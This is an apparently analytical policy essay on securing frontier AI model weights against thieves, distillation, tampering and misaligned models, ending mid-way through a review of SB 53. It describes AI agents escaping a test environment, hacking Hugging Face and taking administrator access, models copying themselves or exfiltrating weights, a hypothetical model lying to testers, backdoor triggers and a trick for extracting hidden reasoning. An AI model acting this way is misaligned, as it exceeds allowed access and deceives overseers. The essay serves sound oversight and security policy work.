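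Acting before the tests were conclusive makes more sense for weight security than for most safeguards. If Anthropic had underestimated Opus 4, it could have added classifiers a month later and limited the harm from then on, but if it had improved security a month after a theft, the thief would still have had a copy. If the extra security had proved unnecessary, Anthropic would have faced some spending and inconvenience, which it could have ended at any time.

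### Which thieves matter?

The people an AI model would help most with a biological weapon are mostly unable to steal the model's weights. A lone attacker with a science degree might gain a great deal from expert advice but has little chance of breaking into a well-defended developer. A state can break in, but it can also hire expert biologists. A lone attacker would usually benefit from a theft only if someone more capable stole the weights and then sold them, published them or charged for their use.

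Criminal hackers and disgruntled employees could both steal a model and make it available to others. SL3 is meant to stop both groups. RAND says it also covers well-resourced terrorist organisations, which might steal a model and use it themselves. SL3 is therefore a sensible minimum for a model that could help novices make weapons. SL2 is not enough because it doesn't cover insiders, and a single employee who posts the weights online can give any novice access to the model.

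Anthropic leaves targeted operations by states out of ASL-3 on the grounds that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This reasoning is plausible if a state keeps a stolen model to itself, but weaker if the state passes it to an allied armed group or loses it. In 2017, for example, someone published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

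Even if criminals cannot break into a developer, they may get its model after a state steals it. If a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing the model while it is still dangerous, and then a 10 percent chance of letting it spread, criminals have a 5 percent chance of getting it. That is a serious risk for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and in this case only protection against states reduces it. Such protection helps less if comparable open-weight models soon appear, because criminals can then download one.

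Cyberattacks further weaken the case for stopping at SL3. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced attackers who use AI to do more of what they already do well. Those attackers include the state groups that ASL-3 excludes, and they would gain directly from a stolen model even if no novice ever used it.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) gives a recent reason for concern. It reports that US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had each developed software that can break some of the encryption protecting financial systems, communications and national security information. The NSA called discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah. Neither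 article says that a thief could reproduce the discoveries from stolen weights alone. If a thief could, foreign intelligence services would be among the most worrying, because The Free Press Journal also reports that the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

### Could criminals run a stolen frontier model?

Hobbyists who stole weights would be little cause for worry, because they lack the chips and engineers to use them. A sceptic may say the same of most criminals, but the argument is less convincing for the organised groups that SL3 is meant to stop.

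A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, a 2025 design, has a little over two terabytes of memory on the chips. A model with one terabyte of weights fits on one such server, and a four-terabyte model needs two or three. Assuming each chip costs $5 an hour to rent, three servers cost $120 an hour, or about $86,000 a month. The crime syndicates RAND describes have up to $1 million for an operation, so they could afford several months. An individual hacker with $10,000 could afford about three and a half days.

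If removing the refusals took a hundred times as much computing as in the Llama 2 experiment, it would cost an extra $20,000, which a syndicate could still afford.

Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Replacing the developer's software could take good engineers weeks or months, and a company renting out the servers might become suspicious in the meantime. Some thieves would presumably give up.

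But only one group has to succeed. It could then sell the model's answers over the internet, as the developer does, to customers who need no hardware or expertise. Police might be able to find and shut down that service. If the group instead published a working copy with the software to run it, anyone able to rent the servers could use the model, and there would be no single service to shut down.

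## Why do people worried about national security want weights protected?

A rival state already has the servers and engineers that a criminal group would struggle to find, and no police force will shut down its copy. Unlike a criminal group, it may want the model in order to catch up in AI. The national-security camp believes the United States is ahead of China in AI and that being ahead brings military and economic power. They want developers to protect weights because a thief could get in one operation what the leader spent billions of dollars to build.

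Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep this lead by restricting, to varying degrees, which AI chips companies may sell to China. With fewer or weaker chips, Chinese developers need more time and money to train a frontier model. A developer that steals the weights gets the model without having to train it. Chip controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and the US gets much less in return if China can copy the finished model.

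### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this case in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He feared the theft of a future model that could do AI research itself, though he didn't think stealing GPT-4 would help China much. A developer could run many copies of the future model, use their work to build a better one, and have that model do the next round of research. Aschenbrenner expected this to make progress extremely fast, which he calls an intelligence explosion. If China stole the model just before the explosion, it could start the same process, even if its own developers had been far behind.

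Stolen models normally lose their value as newer ones overtake them. But a model that can do research helps the thief build its successor, so one theft could erase the whole lead.

Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that strict security would slow American developers down. A single company has a reason to refuse a 10 percent slowdown, because it may lose customers to its competitors. But if every American company accepts the slowdown, he argues, the country keeps its lead and still advances at 90 percent of its former speed, which is better than losing the whole lead to theft. This is a good argument for making security compulsory, since no company then gains by neglecting it. It is a weaker argument for any particular level of security, because it compares a small, certain slowdown with a theft that he treats as certain and complete.

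Aschenbrenner thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, might exist by 2027. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Kannegieter objected that the essay's timeline rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A later date would make protection less urgent, but the work could not be postponed by the full length of the delay, because hardware and buildings that can withstand attacks by a state take years to prepare.

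Aschenbrenner also predicted that within 12 to 24 months American companies would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and no one has publicly shown that such a leak happened. However, one of the techniques he wanted companies to guard was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, which it had trained this way to reason through problems step by step. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. The idea could have spread without any theft.

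### What US officials complain about

The official statements of 2026 are about China copying American AI, mostly by means other than stealing weights. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused China of an "industrial-scale" campaign to distil American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports his claim that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. He described the results cautiously, saying the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

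The State Department then told its diplomats around the world to raise the matter with other governments, according to a Reuters report cited in a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Future American export controls and sanctions are likely to target models and algorithms more directly, according to the commentary.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens of text through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main American model families.

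| Company | When, according to the agencies | What it wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | Reasoning, writing, legal work and agent tasks, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering and mathematics, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service and images, for its Qwen models |
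| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering, for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent tasks, for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

American developers don't offer their models in China, so the companies allegedly went through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a developer blocked one route, their software switched automatically to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes one trick for extracting the reasoning a model produces before its answer, which developers usually hide. The operator asks the model to imagine and narrate how it might have reached an answer it has already given.

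A developer could reach SL5 and still sell the answers that a rival uses for training.

### How much did distillation give the Chinese companies?

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, but the numbers they give don't show whether this is true. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek says it used to train V3. But the later stages of training use far less data than the first, and a modest number of well-chosen examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion would cost $150,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

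Some details of the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, several months after the original R1. The agencies may mean the updates DeepSeek made to both models during 2025. If so, distilling GPT-5 can't explain DeepSeek's early success, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and were released early enough. The models that Moonshot AI allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

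The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek itself had warned that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research. They cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million figure was therefore a poor measure of what it takes to catch up, even without counting distillation.

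China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the charge in the summer, after American officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling leading US models to build Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, records the ministry denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second claim is true of distillation in general, since developers routinely use their own large models to train smaller ones, but it does little to answer the charge of using disguised accounts.

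The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web rightly points out that this does not mean Beijing directed them. The distinction matters for weight security because a company that buys answers through intermediaries may have no access to the state hackers whom SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

The campaigns are also weak evidence that Chinese companies don't have stolen weights. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If Chinese companies also had the weights of Claude and GPT, they would have little reason to disguise millions of questions to those models. But an intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and kept them from the companies.

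### What only theft can take

A rival can distill a model only if the developer lets customers use it. To get the capability of a model that the developer keeps for its own staff, the rival has to steal the weights, learn the methods or develop them itself. Aschenbrenner's research model would probably be internal in this way, at least at first. Weight security therefore preserves more of a developer's lead when its best model is internal than when that model is on sale.

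A distilled model may also be worse than the original in ways that benchmarks miss. It learns from a sample of the original's answers and may do poorly on tasks that those answers didn't cover. Someone with the stolen weights has the whole model, including abilities that its developer never advertised. A state that wants to find software flaws or plan military operations may care about those abilities in particular.

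Developers have some defences against distillation, but these involve managing customers more than guarding files. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs, such as accounts that run around the clock or new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately. The agencies suggest checking customers' identities more strictly and quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would sometimes get worse answers too, and couldn't know it.

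Before the advisory came out, Tom Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the American government's plan would frighten Chinese labs. If he is right, weight security will have to be judged for some time as one of several imperfect barriers.

### The harder secret to keep

Training methods can leak too, and guarding the weight file does little to stop that. Aschenbrenner thought the methods were more valuable than the weights. He guessed that chip controls perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese developers, and that American training methods could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times as much computing, if companies kept them secret.

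Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold saving each year. At that rate, a Chinese developer that paid three times as much for computing could make up for it by acquiring about a year's worth of methods it didn't already have.

The RAND researchers identified 44 attack vectors for stealing insights. Most come from the earlier study of weights, but six are new:

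- questioning employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- recruiting or exploiting former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later collects and leaks secrets

Five of the six ways an insight can leak work because a person can see, hear or remember it. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought even amateurs could exploit several vectors, including exposed passwords and former employees. They worried most about people, above all employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party.

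Some of the leakage is legal. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. This is hearsay, but companies often recruit from one another, and engineers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Aschenbrenner also mentions a theft case, in which a Google employee pasted confidential AI code into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Like engineers who change jobs, he took know-how rather than weights.

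Even Aschenbrenner's historical example is about a method. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, had no published result to check against, and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb project. If he is right, withholding the measurements did more to preserve the Allied lead than guarding any finished weapon.

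Weights are worth guarding even before the insights are safe. RAND's levels for insights build on its levels for weights, so a developer that wants to protect its insights has to secure its weights too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and only level 2 on insights. Strict protection for insights interferes more with daily work, since it restricts what researchers may say, where they may travel and which colleagues they may consult. A country that wants to preserve a lead may sensibly begin with weights, which it can protect with less disruption.

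### What a thief can do without many chips

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and the number of chips limits how much work the model can do. If the American developer has a million chips for running the model and the thief has 200,000 of the same kind, the thief can run a fifth as many copies. If those copies do AI research, the developer can do more of it with the same model and would probably pull ahead again.

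Chip controls therefore keep some of their value after a theft. Aschenbrenner expects developers to need far larger clusters for running models than for training them, so the chips for running models may become the more important limit. But he also thinks China may be able to build data centres and power plants faster than the United States, so a theft that merely made the two countries' models equal could be enough for China to win.

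Whether a chip shortage would protect the United States also depends on what the thief wants to do with the weights. Serving hundreds of millions of customers or running a huge automated laboratory takes an enormous number of chips. An intelligence service that wants help breaking into a few hundred networks needs far fewer, and no realistic export control would stop a major state from getting that many.

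### A worked example

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and a theft would erase that lead. If the chance of theft is 50 percent, the expected lead, meaning the average weighted by the chance of each outcome, is four months. Suppose also that stronger security would cut the chance of theft to 10 percent but slow the developer's progress by 10 percent over 20 months, which would set it back two months. The developer would then have a 90 percent chance of keeping a six-month lead, so its expected lead would rise to 5.4 months and the upgrade would be worth the delay.

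If the chance of theft before the upgrade was only 20 percent, the expected lead without the upgrade is 6.4 months, and the upgrade makes the developer worse off. The upgrade breaks even when the initial chance of theft is about 33 percent.

The general rule is short. Call the lead L and the cost of security c, both in months, and let p and q be the chances of theft without and with the upgrade. The upgrade increases the expected lead if

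p > 1 − (1 − c/L) × (1 − q).

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Assumption | Expected lead without upgrade, at a 50% chance of theft | Expected lead with upgrade | Break-even chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.0 months | 5.4 months | 33% |
| Security costs one month, not two | 4.0 months | 6.3 months | 21% |
| Security cuts the chance of theft only to 30% | 4.0 months | 4.2 months | 48% |
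| Theft erases only half the lead | 6.0 months | 5.7 months | 58% |
| Distillation has already cut the lead to four months | 2.0 months | 1.8 months | 55% |

Distillation, insights and chips matter in the last two rows. If the thief lacks the chips to use a stolen model fully, or the methods to build the next one, a theft erases less of the lead and expensive security is harder to justify. If rivals are catching up by distillation anyway, the security protects a smaller lead at the same cost.

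Reducing the chance of theft to 10 percent may also be optimistic. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something like a government project. Such a project might set the leader back by more than two months. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on an online forum, argues that security strong enough to stop states would slow research a lot. So if the only aim is to preserve the lead, SL5 is not a no-regret measure, because it could delay the leader by more months than it saves.

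### Where the example is too simple

An average counts every month of lead as equally valuable, which is probably wrong. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin, including time for caution, and a lead of one to two months would give it none. In the original example, the developer chooses between a 50 percent chance of an eight-month lead and a 90 percent chance of a six-month lead. If its plans need seven months, it should choose the eight-month option, even though the average is lower. If three months is enough, it should choose the six-month option, which almost doubles its chance of success.

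The example also has only one developer, while a thief can choose among several. Suppose three American companies have equally good models, two have cut their yearly chance of theft to 10 percent, and the third remains at 50 percent. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 percent. If all three reach 10 percent, it falls to 27 percent. The country gains very little from the first two companies' spending until the third also improves its security, which is a stronger reason for a common requirement than any company's own calculation.

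If the example included the harm a thief might do with the model, security would be worthwhile even at a lower chance of theft. The example also leaves out sabotage. A state that breaks into a training cluster might damage the model instead of copying it, and strong access controls would help against both theft and sabotage.

Finally, a government can try to deter theft as well as make it harder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first by importance. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that several recommendations could bring it business. Deterrence is not among their examples,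 so there is less reason to suspect bias in this result than in some of the others.

In the worked example, a threat of retaliation that lowered the chance of theft from 50 to 35 percent would raise the expected lead to 5.2 months, nearly as much as the expensive upgrade would, without slowing any research. But a state has little to fear from the threat unless it expects the victim to notice the theft and identify the thief, so deterrence depends on much of the same monitoring that developers need to protect the weights.

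## Why do people worried about misaligned AI want weights protected?

People worried about misaligned AI often want to preserve the same lead as the national-security camp, but they want it to give developers time to find out whether a new model is safe. This may take months, because current tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it is inclined to do. This camp also wants few people to run models that nobody fully understands, and wants to stop such models from copying themselves. Some hope for an international agreement to limit AI, and inspectors would need some way to check compliance.

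### A lead as time to be careful

Suppose a developer's newest model is very capable, but testers notice that it sometimes lies to them about what it has done. The developer can release it anyway or hold it back and find out why. If the next developer is six months behind, the first can spend four months on the problem and still be ahead. But if a rival has stolen the weights, it can use the same model immediately. The delay then protects far fewer people and uses up what remains of the developer's lead.

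The risk of theft can discourage caution even if no theft happens, because a developer usually can't tell whether someone has copied the weights. If the yearly chance of theft is 50 percent, the chance during a four-month pause is about 21 percent. If better security cuts the yearly chance to 10 percent, the chance during the pause falls to about 3 percent. The higher risk makes it much easier for managers to justify hurrying.

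Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply this argument to a whole country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with misaligned AI. They argue that if chip export controls and very strong weight security kept the United States ahead, its government could control frontier AI through domestic rules alone. It wouldn't have to fear frontier development elsewhere, "at least in the short term".

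Weight security protects a developer's lead only against theft. If the nearest competitor is two months behind through its own research, the developer's lead is two months, however well it guards its weights. Rivals can also catch up by distillation, which Anthropic thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. They can't distill a model while its developer holds it back for testing, because they have no access to its outputs.

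A lead of a few months may be too short to fix the fault if nobody yet knows how. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries. A secure lead lets a developer slow down, but the developer may use the time to get further ahead instead.

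### A second operator who knows less

A thief who gets the weights doesn't necessarily get what the developer has learned about the model. The test reports and lists of odd behaviour are in other files, and some of what the engineers know isn't written down.

Much of a model's good behaviour also comes from the software and standing instructions that surround it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how often a model attacked the computer systems around it while working on hacking tasks. By the company's own measurement, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A thief who took only the weights could write new instructions, but would first have to realise that the model needed them.

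The thief will probably change the model too. He may train it further to remove its refusals, and Hossain and colleagues found that even benign fine-tuning made models more harmful. If the copy then behaves strangely, he can't ask the developer why. A state that wants to hide the theft may not even tell its own safety researchers what they are working on.

Extra operators add risk even when all of them are careful. If each operator of a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of four operators has an accident that year is about 19 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but the overall chance rises with the number of operators whatever the figure.

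A reasonable reply is that a state has no more use for a disobedient model than a company has, so it has its own reasons to test what it steals. The state might also have trained a comparable model within a year, with less safety training than the stolen one received. In that case, the theft would bring the danger forward, and the stolen model might even be safer than the one the state would have built. This reply is fairly convincing for a state with a large laboratory and good researchers, but much less so for a criminal group, which could never have built the model and has little reason to study it.

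### Keeping a model from copying itself

Barriers that stop people from copying a model's weights may also hinder self-exfiltration, in which the model copies out its own weights. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave an early statement of this argument in his 2023 blog post *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*.

For Leike, a developer controls a model if it can restrict, move, take down or delete it, which for now roughly means that the model runs on the developer's own servers. A developer that notices such a model causing harm can stop it, which limits the damage. If a copy runs on someone else's server, the developer has to rely on that server's owner to stop it, and the owner may not respond. There may also be copies that nobody ever finds. Leike therefore thought that, for misalignment, the key thing to test was whether a model could steal its own weights.

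To copy its own weights out of its developer's systems, a model would have to get help from an employee or find a flaw in those systems. Its ability to do either depends on the defences as well as the model, so Leike wanted developers to test models against their own engineers and the software that secures their actual servers. If a model can't get out, its developer doesn't have to prove that it wouldn't try. Otherwise, the developer needs strong evidence that the model is aligned, which is much harder to obtain than evidence that it can't get out.

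Better security gives alignment researchers more time. But Leike points out that as security improves, only more capable models can escape, so the escapes that do happen cause more harm.

He didn't think an escape would necessarily be catastrophic. An escaped model would need many chips and world-class research skills to improve itself, so newer models would probably overtake it. He thought it was more likely to do something like pay its computing bills through crime. This was a reasonable guess in 2023, when he judged the best models "still pretty bad" at the dangerous tasks developers were testing, but it becomes less reassuring as models get better at AI research.

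Leike also expected developers to work hard to prevent self-exfiltration, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Commercial motives haven't been enough so far. Anthropic admits that its protections are insufficient against sophisticated insiders, and a capable model working inside the company has much in common with such an insider.

Leike thanks Leopold Aschenbrenner for comments on the post. A year later, Aschenbrenner published the essay that framed weight security as a matter of competition with China. The two camps therefore didn't come to agree entirely independently, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence that weight security is a no-regret measure.

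### Where theft security and containment differ

Theft security is designed to stop outsiders and disloyal employees. The attackers on RAND's scale, from a lone hobbyist to a state operation with 1,000 staff, are all people. Containing a misaligned AI means restraining a system that the developer has put to work inside the company. It may write code or start jobs on a cluster, using permissions that staff gave it. Some measures work against both threats, and others against only one.

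| Measure | Effect on a human thief | Effect on a model at work inside |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on staff | Keep out some spies | None |
| Fewer employees with access to weights | Leaves fewer people to bribe | Leaves fewer people to persuade or deceive |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the copying of a large file | Slows it equally, but doesn't restrict what the model does inside |
| Isolated network | Keeps most outsiders away | Makes it harder to get out, but not to misuse what is inside |
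| Monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning | Little | Gives staff a chance to notice misbehaviour and stop it |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident is evidence of weak containment, but OpenAI has not reported that any weights left its servers.

*But have the weights left the server*, an essay on an online forum, called on OpenAI to prove that no copy of its model's weights had escaped, however unlikely an escape was. Commenters replied that developers almost certainly store a model's weights on separate machines from the ones where it runs code, and guard the machines holding the weights much better. They are probably right that self-exfiltration was unlikely, but one of them admitted that the separation was only a guess, and outsiders cannot check it.

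A misaligned model could cause trouble by starting unauthorised copies of itself on the developer's own machines. Wiblin describes a study at four AI companies in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that models could already do this in a minimal form but were too clumsy to cause meaningful damage. Because no weights would leave the company, a developer could meet every requirement against theft and still have this problem.

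The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted treated attacks by an AI model on its own host separately from theft by states. They ranked research on these attacks fifth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked detailed permissions for AI agents third for importance, well above hardware that guards weights against tampering. A weight security requirement could follow this advice by treating agents as insiders, giving them narrow permissions and recording what they do.

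### Tampering

An attacker may want to change a model instead of copying it. He could alter the weights or the training data so that the model writes faulty code whenever its input contains a certain phrase and otherwise behaves normally. Ordinary tests would miss this unless a tester happened to use the phrase. The model would then have an aim that the attacker intended but its developers did not.

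Keeping the weights secret does little to stop tampering. A limit on outgoing data has no effect, because the harmful change comes in from outside and may be tiny. An attacker who corrupts training data may not need to enter the developer's network, since developers collect much of that data from public web pages. Developers therefore have to control who can change their files as well as who can read them. Requiring two people to approve access helps with both, if the rule also covers changes.

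A developer can also calculate a fingerprint of the finished weights, a short number that almost certainly changes if any weight changes. If the fingerprint is the same when the model goes into service, nobody has altered the file in between. But if the training data was corrupt, the developer will be protecting a corrupt model. To catch that, it needs records of where the data came from and researchers who can search the model for behaviour the tests missed. Strict limits on access leave fewer people to do that search.

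AI systems could tamper with models too. If a developer uses one model to help train the next, a misaligned model might corrupt the training data or pass on its own aims. Barriers against copying wouldn't prevent this, because the model would be doing work the developer had assigned it.

### Knowing where every copy runs

Some people in this camp would prefer the United States and China to agree on limits to dangerous AI, since a lead eventually runs out. Each government would want evidence that the other was complying. Some limits can be verified only if weights stay at known sites, but others can be verified without this, although people sometimes claim that all limits require it.

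The two governments might agree to run a certain model only under supervision, with software that blocks forbidden uses. Inspectors could check this at the data centres they know about, but a single secret copy elsewhere would defeat the purpose. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the most promising way to account for every running copy is to keep the weights in a few monitored data centres. They rate this moderately feasible and estimate it would take one to five years to develop.

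Such an agreement needs more than protection against theft. A developer at SL5 may be able to keep foreign states out, but it can still send its own weights anywhere. For China to trust an American data centre, the security would have to stop the developer and the US government from removing a copy. The US would need the same assurance about Chinese data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might collaborate on the security. Foreign experts would then learn how some of a country's most closely guarded sites work, and people who want weights protected because they fear China would probably object.

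Other ways to control where a model runs have their own problems. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could use them, but those chips would have to be secure enough. Governments could also restrict nearly all the world's AI chips to approved models. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to six years, and think it is probably infeasible if the model can run on consumer hardware.

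A limit on training depends much less on knowing where the weights are. Inspectors would track the chips and check how data centres had used them, to confirm that the unexplained hours were too few for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only very slowly with anything outside. The outside connection is fast enough to send answers to users, but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a larger training run. It would also hinder weight theft and self-exfiltration.

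Theft could undermine a limit on training. If two states agree not to train models above a certain size, one of them could steal a larger existing model, and inspectors would have no training run to detect.

These benefits depend on governments reaching an agreement, which they may never do. Scher and Thiergart still list weight security among the measures that need an early start, because the work takes years and a crisis might not leave enough time. They also warn that their mechanisms probably wouldn't withstand a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. An agreement would therefore have to take effect before anyone builds the systems this camp fears most.

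### Letting outsiders in

People worried about misalignment rely heavily on researchers and evaluators outside the companies, because developers have commercial reasons to believe their own models are safe. Isolated networks and short access lists keep out these researchers and evaluators as well as thieves. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Containing the prototype this way was sensible, but it makes an especially informative example of misbehaviour harder to study.

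Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, responded that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on people sharing models openly, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the incident also gives it some independent support.

OpenAI did let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. The outside review therefore left out the days that may matter most for judging how far the agents got inside the company.

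Some developers want more outside scrutiny. On the day of the Financial Times report on weak security, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. Giving evaluators access conflicts with the advice to reduce the number of people who have it, since a spy could recruit an evaluator as easily as an employee.

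The severity of the conflict depends on what the evaluator needs. An evaluator can question a model without access to its weights. To test how the model behaves after further training, the evaluator can send training data to the developer and question the retrained model. Studying the numbers inside the model is harder to arrange, because the evaluator's software has to run on the machines that hold them.

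Scher and Thiergart discuss doing that kind of work in trusted execution environments, protected parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. The evaluator's code examines the model and returns a result without either side seeing the other's sensitive data. The technology can also help confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer uses, not a tamer version prepared for inspectors. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The arrangement also suits planned tests better than open-ended research, where each surprise leads to new code that both sides must approve.

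Another proposal is to have an AI system examine the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Scher and Thiergart think this could take one to four years to develop. The system would have to be trustworthy and hard to manipulate, and people worried about misalignment doubt it would be. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections are less precise, but governments could arrange both within a year, and neither requires access to the weights.

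The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted saw a need for both protection and scrutiny. They ranked confidential computing, the technology behind these protected environments, fourth in importance and better methods for auditing AI companies seventh. Irregular sells audits, so the auditing result deserves some caution.

A law could require developers to protect their weights and also give evaluators access through a controlled interface. The law would have to specify who chooses the evaluators and what they may examine, because hardware can't settle those questions. If the developer decides, it can cite security to refuse any outsider's request to see something embarrassing.

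## What do laws and company policies require, and who has backed them?

Written rules partly reflect the camps' apparent agreement on weight security. Laws in California and New York mention weights, the European Union requires developers to protect their most capable models, and Congress has told the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys. But most of these texts let the developer decide how strong its protection should be, and most of their supporters have praised other parts of them.

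### California's clause

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

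The law sets no minimum level of protection. A company could comply with this clause by describing and carrying out the measures in RAND's SL1, which might stop an amateur. If it promises stronger protection, it must provide it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

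This arrangement gives companies a reason to be vague, because a specific promise, such as requiring two people to approve every access to the weights, is easier to break and easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" controls. A company can also weaken its promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can redact details that would help an attacker, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with less to check.

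Neither California nor New York, which copied the clause, defines "unreleased". The word exempts open-weight models, since a developer can't secure weights it has already published. A closed model on sale is harder to classify, because the company has released the model but kept the weights. The same section of California's law makes developers publish a model's "release date" when they begin offering it to customers, so a lawyer could argue that the weights of any model on sale are no longer unreleased. The clause would then protect models still in development but not those customers already use. The better reading is probably that weights stay unreleased until the public can download them, because "unreleased" describes the weights, not the model.

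The clause mentions modification, so it covers tampering as well as theft. It fits self-exfiltration less well, since an AI system isn't normally a "party". A separate item on the list requires the company to describe how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### What New York took out

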